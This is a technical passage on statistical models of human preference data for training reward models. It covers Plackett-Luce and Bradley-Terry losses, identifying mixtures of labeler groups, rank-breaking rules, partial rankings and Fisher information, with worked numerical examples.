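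Yellott also describes an alternative, based on a 1964 construction by Laha, that is neither Gumbel nor its mirror image. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott comments that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. By contrast, no other noise distribution can produce the full set of pair probabilities that normal noise predicts. Pairs could therefore in principle distinguish normal noise from Gumbel noise, but the two give nearly identical predictions.

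Different mental processes can even give the same choice probabilities for pairs. In a model that Dawkins proposed in 1969, each option has a threshold, and a person chooses at random among the options whose thresholds lie below the person's current level of excitation. For pairs, this gives the same probabilities as a reward with exponential noise. But with three options, the chance of picking the worst one in Dawkins's model doesn't depend on how good the middle one is. In any model of rewards plus independent noise, improving the middle option would always take some choices from the worst.

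Choices among three responses also distinguish Gumbel noise from other noise distributions. Response a wins if it beats both b and c, and both comparisons include the noise in a's score. A pairwise choice depends on only one score difference, but a three-way choice depends on how two differences vary together. This is why Yellott's theorem, which singles out Gumbel noise, requires at least three options.

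In the running example, a is the best of three with probability 57.1% under Gumbel noise and 61.0% under its mirror image, although the pair probabilities are identical. To tell these cases apart, a developer could fit the worths to pairs and then check how often labelers choose a from all three. With 100 labelers, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8-point gap. With 1,000 labelers, it is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the gap but not to be sure of it.

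Full rankings allow more checks of the model than pairs do. With three responses, the model uses two free worth ratios to fit three pair probabilities. This leaves one prediction to test, that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Three responses also have six possible rankings, whose probabilities must sum to one, so five are free and the same two ratios leave three predictions to test. With four responses, pairs leave three predictions to test and rankings leave twenty.

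A failed check does not show which assumption is wrong. The noise distribution may have a different shape, two similar responses may share some of their noise, or the labelers may have different rewards. Yellott warns that the noise distribution cannot be recovered from choices unless the noise is independent across responses.

### Opposite groups that cancel out

Differences between labelers can disappear from pairwise data. Suppose the worths of a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1 for half the labelers and 1, 2 and 4 for the other half. The first group prefers a to b with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so the average is 1/2. The same is true for b against c. For a against c, the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, which also average to 1/2. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all the labelers were indifferent.

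The rankings don't split evenly, as these calculations from the PL formula show:

| Ranking | Labelers who favor a | Labelers who favor c | Both groups together | If everyone were indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40/105 | 5/105 | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| a, c, b | 20/105 | 10/105 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| b, a, c | 24/105 | 6/105 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| b, c, a | 6/105 | 24/105 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| c, a, b | 10/105 | 20/105 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
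| c, b, a | 5/105 | 40/105 | 21.4% | 16.7% |

Response b is ranked in the middle with probability 3/7, or 42.9%, while indifferent labelers would put it there a third of the time. A ranking reveals this difference because it keeps three judgments by the same person together. A developer who splits the rankings into pairs without recording which pairs came from the same ranking would see only that each of the three pairs splits evenly.

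Winner-only feedback reveals part of the pattern. Labelers pick b as the best of three with probability 2/7 and a or c with probability 5/14 each. A single population with worths of 5, 4 and 5 for a, b and c would produce the same probabilities. But that population would prefer a to b in 5/9 of pairs, so a developer who also has the even pairwise splits can tell that no single set of worths explains both the winner choices and the splits.

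Whether missing the two groups matters depends on the developer's goal. All three responses have the same average reward, so a developer who only wants to maximize the average loses nothing here. A developer who wants to personalize responses needs to know about the groups. So does one who wants to avoid serving anyone badly, because response b has worth 2 for everybody, while a and c each have worth 1 for half the labelers.

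An even split can also come from labelers who see no difference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by forced choices, or both. Allowing ties could help separate the two, since labelers with strong opposite preferences should rarely report a tie.

### How many groups full rankings can separate

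The table rules out a single PL population, but it does not show that rankings of three responses can always recover the groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) study populations of k groups, each with its own worths for the same m responses. They ask whether the probabilities of all the full rankings determine each group's size and worths, apart from the groups' arbitrary labels.

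They prove that a model with k groups and m responses is not identifiable when k is at least (m + 1)/2. Two groups and three responses meet this bound exactly, and the method in their proof gives the following example. In one population, a, b and c have worths 1, 2 and 2 for 20% of labelers and 3, 1 and 1 for the other 80%. In another, the worths are 4, 3 and 3 for 70% and 8, 1 and 1 for 30%. Both populations put a first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%, and all six rankings have the same probabilities in both. The first population has a minority who prefer b and c to a, while both groups in the second favor a. Even unlimited full rankings of these three responses could not show whether that minority exists.

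Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of two PL groups is identifiable when there are at least four responses (m ≥ 4). For more groups, they prove a weaker property called generic identifiability, which means the mixture is identifiable except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. This holds when m is at least 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The limit is therefore two groups with six responses and six groups with eight or nine.

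Zhao and colleagues apply the result to an earlier analysis that sorted voters in an Irish election into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Four blocs is over the limit for five candidates, and the generic result requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues do not find such a set, but they argue that the analysis should have discussed the possibility.

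Labelers don't have to rank everything to reveal two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with at least four responses in total, any of these kinds of data is enough:

- lists of the top three
- lists of the top two, together with pairs
- the single best response from sets of two, three and four
- full rankings of sets of four

Winner-only feedback can therefore work if the developer varies the number of responses on offer.

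### One choice from each labeler

The results for fixed sets of responses treat every worth as a separate unknown. A reward model can also learn from how choices change across many responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, analyze this case with a linear reward in which each labeler has their own weights β on known features. They ask whether choices reveal the distribution of β across the population when there are infinitely many labelers and each answers once.

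Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal β in a population where half the labelers have weights β and half have −β. The two halves' probabilities of preferring the first response always add to one, so every pair splits evenly whatever β is. Likewise, in a larger population, replacing a block of indifferent labelers with a block divided equally between β and −β changes no pair probability.

Adding a third option can distinguish divided labelers from indifferent ones. Suppose a response has worth 4 for half the labelers and 1/4 for the rest, and its competitors have worth 1 for everyone. Against one competitor, it wins with probability 4/5 in the first half and 1/5 in the second. The average is 1/2, the same as if every labeler were indifferent. Against two competitors, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/9, which average 38.9%, compared with 33.3% for indifferent labelers.

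Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that choices of the best response identify the whole distribution of β under four conditions. Labelers must choose from at least three responses. The features of each response must vary over an open set that includes zero, so that they vary in every direction. The weights β must be independent of the features the labeler sees. Finally, mₗ, the average of the lth power of β's length, must be finite for every positive integer l, and the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This requirement on the sum, called Carleman's condition, keeps the averages from growing so fast that they no longer determine the distribution, and most common distributions satisfy it.

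This result is compatible with the failure of three-response rankings in Zhao and colleagues' work, where labelers all rank the same three responses. In the theorem's setting, labelers choose from endlessly varied sets, and the linear reward ties all those choices to the same weights. The theorem is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions of a linear reward and varied responses. Independence is plausible when a developer assigns prompts and responses at random, but it may fail when people rate answers in their own conversations, because their tastes influence what they ask. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

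They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases describing a personality. The EM-DPO algorithm alternated between estimating which group each user belonged to and training a separate language model for each group. Moving from two phrases to three raised accuracy for the opposite groups from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%. For the third group, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true group labels and more data reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. The experiment also can't isolate the benefit of identifiability, because a choice among three responses gives more information than a choice between two even when all users have the same preferences.

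### Several pairs from the same labeler

Pairs can also reveal the groups if the developer knows which answers came from the same person. For example, the labelers with worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4 might each compare a with c, then make an equivalent comparison for a second prompt. If the two judgments are independent given the labeler's group, the labeler makes the same choice both times with probability 16/25 + 1/25, or 68%. Indifferent labelers would do so 50% of the time. The votes still split evenly overall, but the developer can detect the groups from how often labelers repeat their choice.

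Chidambaram and colleagues prove a stronger result for a single labeler. If the feature differences in that person's pairs span the parameter space, and we know the probability of each preference, the log-odds form a set of linear equations with one solution for the person's weights, β. This is impractical for a large reward model because the number of different pairs has to grow with the number of features. Finding a few groups of labelers takes much less data than learning each person's weights.

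In a second simulation, each of 1,500 training users answered 32 pairwise questions based on opinion polls from four countries. EM-DPO reached accuracies of 71.0% to 76.7% across the countries, close to the 70.3% to 77.9% of models trained with the true country labels. This is consistent with linked pairs being enough, but the evidence is weak because a single model trained on all users' answers reached 68.1% to 75.4%.

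Linking different people's judgments of the same pair can also reveal the average reward, which can't be recovered from anonymous pairs. Suppose a has eight times the worth of b for half the labelers, and b has twice the worth of a for the other half. The average reward gap is (ln 8 − ln 2)/2, or about 0.69. A randomly chosen labeler prefers a with probability 11/18, so a BTL model fitted to all the answers gives a gap of ln(11/7), or about 0.45. If one labeler from each group judges the pair, both prefer a with probability 8/27 and both prefer b with probability 2/27. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, and half its logarithm is the average reward gap of 0.69.

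*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a training loss that counts only the pairs on which all users agree can recover the optimal policy when each user follows BTL. To use this loss, the developer needs a judgment from every kind of user on the same pair, which is hard to get when most comparisons receive a single label.

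## Fitting the whole ranking or splitting it into pairs

A developer who has complete rankings can train the reward model on either of two losses. Let r₁ be the reward of the response that the labeler ranked first, r₂ the reward of the one ranked second, and so on. The full-ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's PL probability:

L(full) = Σₖ [ln(exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + …) − rₖ].

Here k runs from 1 to K − 1, and the sum inside the logarithm runs from place k down to last place. The pair-splitting loss adds up the BTL losses of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

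L(pairs) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−[rⱼ − rₖ])), over every place j above a place k.

Suppose a labeler ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, and the reward model gives them rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so their worths are 4, 2 and 1. The full-ranking loss is −ln(4/7) − ln(2/3) = 0.560 + 0.405, or about 0.97. The pair-splitting loss is −ln(2/3) − ln(4/5) − ln(2/3), or about 1.03.

The two losses have different scales, so the smaller one does not mean a better fit. If all three rewards were equal, the full-ranking loss would be ln 6, or 1.79, and the pair-splitting loss would be 3 ln 2, or 2.08. The full-ranking loss corresponds to a real probability, 40/105. The pair-splitting loss corresponds to 32/90, one of six products that add up to only 74/90 because they leave out the cycles. Statisticians call such a loss a quasi-likelihood because it has the form of a likelihood but is not the probability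 of the data under any model of rankings.

### How each loss changes the rewards

Training moves each reward in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on how steeply the loss changes. We call this amount the push on the reward.

With the full-ranking loss, each pick pushes up the reward of the picked response by one minus its predicted probability and pushes down the reward of each remaining response by that response's predicted probability. When the labeler picks response a from all three, the pushes are +3/7 for a, −2/7 for b and −1/7 for c. When the labeler then picks b over c, the pushes are +1/3 for b and −1/3 for c.

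With pair splitting, each pair pushes the winner up and the loser down by the probability that BTL gave to the opposite result. The pair a over b moves both rewards by 1/3, a over c moves them by 1/5, and b over c by 1/3. An expected win therefore changes little, while an upset changes a lot. The table gives the total pushes for the most probable ranking and for its reverse:

| Response | Full ranking, after a, b, c | Pair splitting, after a, b, c | Full ranking, after c, b, a | Pair splitting, after c, b, a |
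|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.43 | +0.53 | −1.24 | −1.47 |
| b | +0.05 | 0 | +0.38 | 0 |
| c | −0.48 | −0.53 | +0.86 | +1.47 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same updates apply to the feature weights. The full-ranking loss compares the features of each picked response with the average features of the responses available at that step, weighted by their predicted probabilities of being picked. The pair-splitting loss adds up the feature differences between winners and losers, each multiplied by the probability the model gave to the opposite result.

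Han and Xu show that the push from pair splitting equals a response's expected rank minus its actual rank. Under the current rewards, b beats a with probability 1/3 and c beats a with probability 1/5, so the expected rank of a is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or 1.53. The labeler ranked it first, so the push is 0.53. The expected rank of b is exactly 2, so pair splitting doesn't change its reward when the labeler ranks it second. The full-ranking loss also depends on which responses b beat. For the ranking c, b, a, it gives b an upward push of 0.38, because b's only win was over a, the strongest response.

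The two losses also differ in how hard they push on the top and bottom of a ranking. With nine responses of equal reward, pair splitting pushes the top one up by 4 and the bottom one down by 4, while the full-ranking loss pushes the top one up by 0.89 and the bottom one down by 1.83. Under PL, a weak response is more likely to finish first by luck than a strong one is to finish last, so finishing last is stronger evidence about a response than finishing first.

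### Computing cost

Nearly all the computation for either loss goes into running the reward model once on each of the K responses. The arithmetic on the resulting K rewards takes almost no time compared with a pass through a network with billions of parameters. For the full-ranking loss, a program can compute all the sums by starting from last place and adding one exponential at a time. For pair splitting, it calculates one logarithm per pair, or 36 for nine responses.

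Splitting rankings into pairs saved time in an older setting, where each item has its own worth and no neural network is involved. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, counted how often each item beat each of the others, then solved a set of linear equations for the worths. With n rankings of m items, counting all the pairs takes time proportional to m²n, while a standard algorithm for maximizing the Plackett-Luce likelihood takes time proportional to m³n at every iteration.

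Han and Xu report that full rankings require much more computation, which grows with the factorial of the number of items. For this reason, they avoided the full-ranking estimator for a set of horse races with up to 14 horses. But the factorial comes from their formula for the estimator's standard errors, which sums over the possible orders, and a developer who only wants to train a reward model doesn't need that sum.

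### How InstructGPT trained on its rankings

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million.

Training adjusts the model's parameters after each small batch of data. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, so that pairs from the same ranking ended up in different batches, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. It learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The team's explanation was that each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so it can contribute to K − 1 separate updates. With nine responses, the model can be trained on the same text up to eight times in one pass, and this model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

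The team solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch. The reward model then reads each response once, and the training program adds up the gradients from all the pairs before updating the parameters once. This also saves computing time. By the paper's count, nine responses need nine passes through the network, where separate pairs would need 36. Separate pairs would need 72 if the program scored both responses in every pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons, though they give no figures when they describe the change.

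They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. A ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) then has the same total weight as a ranking of four (6 pairs), so each of its pairs counts one sixth as much.

Apart from this weighting, grouping the pairs changes the path of training but not which rewards minimize the loss. The path changes because the optimizer no longer updates the parameters between pairs from the same ranking. The full-ranking PL loss also keeps each ranking together, since it needs all K rewards at once. The InstructGPT paper compares shuffled pairs with grouped pairs, so its results support keeping a ranking together but not choosing pairs over the PL loss.

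### Why dependent pairs still give the right rewards

Although the pairs in a ranking are not independent, pair splitting still converges to the true rewards if labelers follow the PL model.

Over thousands of rankings of a, b and c, the part of the loss that concerns a and b depends only on the share of rankings with a above b. Under PL this share approaches 2/3, the same value that BTL gives for a and b alone, so this part of the loss is lowest when the fitted probability is also 2/3. The part for b against c is lowest at 2/3, and the part for a against c is lowest at 4/5. Worths of 4, 2 and 1 give all three probabilities, so they minimize the total loss.

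The dependence between pairs doesn't affect this argument, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. If a developer copied every pair a hundred times, the copies would be completely dependent on the originals, but the fitted rewards would be the same. The developer would be wrong to report a hundred times as much data, because the copies add no new evidence. Dependence does affect how much the estimates vary between samples, which the next section covers.

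Han and Xu prove two versions of this result. For a fixed, connected set of responses, they show that the BTL probabilities closest to a PL model have the same rewards as that model. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also show that both estimators converge as the number of responses grows, if the rewards and ranking lengths stay within fixed limits and enough comparisons connect the responses.

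Zhu and colleagues analyze the InstructGPT split and find that both estimators converge when the reward is linear in known features. Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network rather than a set of weights on fixed features, so the theorem does not strictly cover their reward model. The argument about averages still applies if the network can represent the true rewards, but training may not find them.

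The argument only requires the pairs within rankings to follow BTL, which is a weaker assumption than the full PL model. For example, labelers who eliminate the worst response first produce the same pair probabilities as PL labelers, so splitting their rankings into pairs still recovers the worths of 4, 2 and 1. The full-ranking loss assumes they pick the best response first, so its estimates settle at about 3.67, 1.85 and 1, an error that is modest here but that more rankings will not remove.

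### Choosing pairs by their place in the ranking

A developer may want to use fewer pairs, perhaps because a training method expects one pair per prompt. Choosing pairs at random doesn't distort the odds, but choosing them by their place in the ranking can, as the earlier example of keeping only the top two responses showed. Pairing the best response with the worst can also distort the odds, even though the difference between them should be the clearest.

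The running example shows how much this matters. The true odds of a over c are 4. Out of 105 rankings in the PL proportions, a developer who keeps different pairs finds the following:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | a above c | c above a | Odds of a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84 | 21 | 4 |
| Winner against each of the rest | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| Second against third | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| First against second | 20 | 10 | 2 |
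| Adjacent places only | 44 | 16 | 2.75 |
| Each of the rest against the worst | 64 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Best against worst | 40 | 5 | 8 |

Adjacent pairs make the responses look too similar. If a ranks first, c comes second only one time in three, because b is stronger than c. If c ranks first, a comes second two times in three. The developer therefore keeps the pair of a and c twice as often when c ranks first as when a does, which cuts the odds of a beating c from 4 to 2 among pairs from the first two places. Pairs from second and third place have the correct odds, and combining both sets of pairs gives odds of 2.75. Fitting BTL to all the adjacent pairs gives worths of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1.

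Best-against-worst pairs have the opposite problem. When a is ranked first, c comes last two times in three, but when c is ranked first, a comes last only one time in three. This doubles the odds of a over c from 4 to 8. The odds for the other pairs also rise, from 2 to 10/3 for a over b and from 2 to 12/5 for b over c.

These inflated odds still multiply correctly, since 10/3 × 12/5 = 8. BTL therefore fits the pairs perfectly, with worths of 8, 2.4 and 1, and the developer could not tell from the pairs that these worths are wrong. The same is true for any three responses whose rankings follow PL. The reward gap between a and b grows by 74%, but the gap between b and c grows by only 26%, so the error is not just a harmless change in the scale of the rewards.

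The error also depends on the response that the developer throws away. With three responses, the odds of a over c among best-against-worst pairs are

[w(a)/w(c)] × [w(a) + w(b)] / [w(b) + w(c)].

The odds are close to the true value of 4 if b is far better than the others, and approach 16 if b is far worse. The same two responses can therefore appear close or far apart depending on what else the labelers saw, even though they satisfy IIA exactly.

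Every selection in the table still puts a above b and b above c, so a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses might not notice the error. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward differences, because training balances higher reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Exaggerating some gaps more than others changes that balance.

### The rule for complete rankings

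In the selections that work, the developer records the picked response as a winner over every response still available. Because of IIA, a labeler who picks from any set containing both a and c favors a over c by 4 to 1, and recording the pairs this way preserves those odds. Whether the developer records a comparison of a with c depends only on which responses were available before the pick.

If the developer records the picked response against only some of the others, chosen by their final rank, later picks affect which comparisons are recorded. Comparing first with second, or best with worst, has this problem. Comparing second with third avoids it in a ranking of three, because only one response is left after the second pick.

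In 2013, Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that several selections of pairs are consistent under PL: all the pairs, all the pairs that involve at least one of the top k responses, and all the pairs among the bottom k. Selecting only adjacent pairs is not consistent unless every response has the same worth. In 2014, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia proved the general rule in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*. A selection is consistent under PL if and only if each response that is compared with any response ranked below it is compared with every response ranked below it.

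The condition applies to comparisons selected by place in complete rankings. A developer can use some places and ignore others. For example, they can compare only the winner with the rest, or only the last two responses with each other, although the second option leaves most of the ranking unused.

The rule depends on the noise in the labelers' judgments. If the noise is mirror-image Gumbel, the rule reverses, and the developer must compare each response they use with every response ranked above it. If the noise is symmetric, as in Thurstone's normal model, only the full set of pairs works. These results assume the developer fits the pair probabilities of the correct noise model. Keeping only the best and worst from three or more responses fails for every noise shape in the 2014 paper's main class, which covers noise that can take any value and is independent across responses.

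In the 2013 paper's simulations, which used ten items and up to 1,000 PL rankings, adjacent pairs gave larger errors in the worths than all pairs did, and a less accurate order of the items. Adjacent pairs also did poorly on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. That test is less informative because the reference was the full PL fit to the same dataset, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues note that PL does not fit the sushi data well.

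For winner-only feedback, the rule lets a developer replace each choice with pairs of the winner and each other item, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* did. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, use the same split to estimate PL worths while an algorithm decides which items to offer next. The algorithm can use the results so far to choose each set because the odds hold for every set it offers. They also prove how quickly the estimated pair probabilities approach the true ones.

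### Weights and incomplete rankings

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) appears to contradict the results above. It describes full rank-breaking, which uses every available pair with equal weight, as inconsistent, meaning that the error stays above zero even with unlimited data.

The statement concerns partial orders, in which the labeler leaves some responses unordered. The simplest example is reporting only the worst response. If a labeler says that c is the worst of a, b and c, the available pairs are a over c and b over c. Using both gives the odds of 5.8 in the table above, no matter how many labelers answer. The other results concern complete rankings, where every pair is available and using all of them gives a consistent estimate.

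Khetan and Oh repair the method by looking for separators. A separator is a response that the partial order ranks above or below every other response, with at least one below it. The developer then keeps each pair made up of a separator and a response below it. In a complete ranking, every response except the last is a separator, so this procedure keeps all the pairs. A top-m list has m separators when at least one response remains below it, and the procedure again keeps every pair that the list orders.

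Khetan and Oh illustrate the method with six items, which can be read as responses a to f. Suppose the labeler puts a first, e fifth and f last, and prefers b to c, but does not say where d belongs relative to b and c. This partial order contains 13 pairs. Only a and e are separators, so the developer keeps the five wins of a and the win of e over f. The other seven pairs contain information, but using them as ordinary BTL comparisons would bias the estimates. Worst-only feedback has no separators, so the method must discard the label.

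The developer can weight separators differently, as long as all the pairs from one separator have the same weight. In the running example, tripling the weight of the winner's pairs gives 3 × 60 + 24 = 204 results for a over c and 3 × 15 + 6 = 51 for c over a, so the odds are still 4. If the developer instead weights each pair by the distance between the two places, so that first against third counts double, the results are 124 against 26, and the odds rise to about 4.8. Giving more weight to larger differences in rank therefore introduces the same sort of error as keeping only the best and worst.

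Many choices of weights are consistent, so Khetan and Oh choose among them by accuracy. They use the structure of the collected data to derive weights that achieve the best error bound for this kind of estimator. A later section covers error bounds for a finite number of rankings.

Khetan and Oh's analysis assumes that the developer fixes the shape of the partial order before the labeler answers. Asking every labeler for the top two responses satisfies this assumption. Letting labelers stop whenever the remaining responses seem too similar may violate it, because the shape then depends on what they think of the responses. Khetan and Oh leave that case for future work.

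### Calculating the probability of a partial order

A developer can calculate the PL probability of exactly what the labeler reported instead of looking for safe pairs. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with the report. If the labeler says that c is the worst, the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c together have probability 64/105, so the loss is −ln(64/105), about 0.50. Fitting the worths this way uses the worst-only labels without the bias from splitting them into pairs.

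The difficulty is that the number of rankings can grow quickly. If the labeler names only the worst of nine responses, the other eight can appear in 40,320 orders. Twenty unordered responses can appear in more than 10¹⁸ orders.

Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, give a faster method for reports that sort responses into ordered groups but leave the order within each group unknown. For example, a labeler might sort responses into good, acceptable and bad. Suppose every response in group A ranks above every response in group B, and let W be the combined worth of group B. The probability of this result is

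P(A above B) = ∫₀¹ ∏ [1 − u^(w(i)/W)] du, with one factor for each response i in A.

The formula follows from the alarms described earlier, where each response's alarm rings at an average rate equal to its worth and the ranking lists the responses in the order their alarms ring. All of A's alarms must ring before the first one in B. The alarms in B together ring at rate W, so the probability that none of them has rung by time t is u = exp(−Wt). The alarm for response i in A has rung by time t with probability 1 − exp(−w(i)t) = 1 − u^(w(i)/W). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every alarm in A has rung by then. When B's first alarm rings, u is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so integrating the product over that range gives the formula.

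For a and b above c, the integral is

∫₀¹ (1 − u⁴)(1 − u²) du = 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 64/105,

which matches the sum over the two rankings. With more groups, the developer calculates the probability that each group beats everything below it and multiplies the results. The method therefore needs one integral for every group except the last, and a computer can approximate each integral by evaluating the product at a limited number of points.

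Adding up the rankings takes time proportional to S factorial, where S is the size of the largest group above the bottom one. The integrals take time proportional to about S³ for a given accuracy. Ma and colleagues also derive the gradient, so a developer can use the method to train a neural network. They tested it on simulated data and on classification problems that involve choosing relevant labels from a very large set. In the simulations, it recovered the true parameters better than the alternatives, including a method that maximizes a simpler lower bound on the probability. For a and b above c, that lower bound is 2 × 4/7 × 2/7, or 33%, while the true probability is 61%.

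The integrals also help with the six-response example, where the separators a and e divide the responses into the ordered groups a, then b, c and d together, then e, then f. The probability of this arrangement reflects that b, c and d all rank above e and f, which the separator method cannot use. It still leaves out the labeler's preference for b over c. Including that preference means adding up the probabilities of only the rankings that agree with it, which is easy for three responses but takes a lot of computation for large groups.

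These unordered groups are unsuitable for ties, which record a judgment that items are equal. PL gives exact ties zero probability, so a developer who wants to use ties needs a model that allows them.

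## How much information a ranking carries

If labelers follow the PL model, the full-ranking estimator and the pair-splitting estimator both converge to the true rewards. With a limited number of rankings, both have errors, typically of different sizes. Variance measures the typical error as the average squared distance between an estimate and its average over many repetitions of the data collection. In large samples, each estimator's variance is inversely proportional to the number of rankings, so an estimator with 10% more variance needs 10% more rankings to be equally accurate.

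### Fisher information

In the example from the first section, eight of twelve labelers preferred response a to response b, which gave an estimated reward gap of 0.69. Fisher information measures how precisely such data determine the gap.

Let p be the probability that a beats b. At the true gap, a win for a pushes the estimate up by 1 − p, and a win for b pushes it down by p. The average push is zero, and its variance is

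p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This variance is the Fisher information of one comparison. It also equals the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the average push changes as the estimated gap moves away from the true one. This equality holds whenever the loss is the negative logarithm of the data's true probability.

Information adds up over independent judgments, and in large samples the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is one divided by the total information. With p = 2/3, twelve judgments carry 12 × 2/9, or 2.67, so the variance is 0.375 and the standard error is 0.61. That is nearly as large as the estimated gap, so the twelve judgments are weak evidence that a is better at all. A single judgment carries the most information, 0.25, when p is 1/2, and this falls to 0.16 when p is 4/5 and 0.09 when p is 9/10.

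If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information is a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. Let the labeler choose one response from several, and let pₖ be the probability of choosing response k, with features φₖ. The information of that choice is the covariance of the features under these probabilities:

Σₖ pₖ(φₖ − φ̄)(φₖ − φ̄)ᵀ, where φ̄ = Σₖ pₖφₖ.

With a single feature, the information from one choice is the variance of that feature among the available responses. For two responses, this is p(1 − p) times the square of their feature difference. A PL ranking of K responses is a series of K − 1 choices, so its information is the sum of the information from each choice, averaged over which responses remain at that step. The inverse of the ranking's information matrix is the smallest asymptotic variance that any regular estimator can have, and the full-ranking estimator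 attains it.

### The sandwich variance

The pair-splitting loss is not the negative log-probability of any ranking, so its curvature no longer equals the variance of its gradient. If three responses a, b and c are equally good, a beats b half the time and c half the time. If these results were independent, a would beat both with probability 1/4, but in a ranking it comes first with probability 1/3. A response's wins within one ranking tend to occur together, which makes the total gradient more variable than it would be with the same number of independent pairs.

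To get the right variance, we need both quantities. Let A be the average curvature of the loss for one ranking and M the variance of the push from one ranking. At the true rewards, the average push over n rankings differs from zero by chance, with variance M/n. Training moves the rewards until the average push is zero, and the distance they have to move is the push divided by the curvature. The variance of the estimate is therefore

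A⁻¹MA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because M sits between two copies of A⁻¹. For a true likelihood, M equals A and the formula reduces to A⁻¹/n.

If a developer copies every pair a hundred times, as in the earlier example, the curvature grows by a factor of 100 and the variance of the push by a factor of 10,000, so the sandwich variance stays the same while A⁻¹/n falls by a factor of 100. Splitting a ranking into pairs creates a milder version of the same problem. Han and Xu note that the pairs are dependent only within each ranking. Different rankings are independent, so the errors still approach a normal distribution, and only the formula for their variance changes.

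### Zhu and colleagues' theorem

Zhu and colleagues give the large-sample variance of both estimators for rewards that are linear in known features. With θ* for the true weights and n for the number of rankings, their theorem says that

√n(θ̂_full − θ*) → N(0, I⁻¹) and √n(θ̂_pairs − θ*) → N(0, V), with V = A⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] A⁻¹.

Here N(0, ·) is a normal distribution with mean zero and the given variance, and I is the information of one full ranking. The vector G is the sum of the gradients from all the pairs in a ranking, and E[GGᵀ] is the matrix M from the previous paragraphs. The matrix A is the sum over all pairs of p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference.

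The printed formula for I seems to contain an error. It sums over every ordered pair of remaining responses, so it counts each pair twice. With K = 2, the two estimators are the same, but the printed I⁻¹ is half of V. The covariance form given earlier avoids the problem, and the paper's appendix includes the missing factor of 1/2 when it derives the curvature of the loss.

The full-ranking estimator's variance is never larger than the pairwise estimator's, whatever the reward gap. Zhu and colleagues take this from older results on M-estimators, which minimize a sum of losses. The theorem does not give the size of the difference.

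They also ran a simulation with 10 to 500 rankings, each of either four or nine responses. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and generated the rankings from the PL model. Both estimators converged, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four. Because the simulated labelers followed the PL model exactly and the estimators used the right features, the experiment checks the theorem but provides no evidence about human labelers.

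### Counting a ranking in pairs

We can calculate how large the difference is when all the responses to a prompt have nearly equal rewards. We derived the results below from the formulas above, and they are not published findings.

Suppose the developer draws the responses to each prompt independently, and let C be the covariance of their features. When m responses remain, a labeler picks each with probability 1/m. The covariance of the m responses' features around their own mean is (1 − 1/m)C on average, which is why statisticians divide by m − 1 when they estimate a variance from a sample. A choice from m responses therefore carries (1 − 1/m)C of information on average.

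One pair carries C/2, and a winner-only choice from K responses carries ((K − 1)/K)C. For a full ranking, we add up the choices from K responses, K − 1 responses and so on down to two:

(1 − 1/K)C + (1 − 1/(K − 1))C + … + (1 − 1/2)C = (K − H_K)C, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

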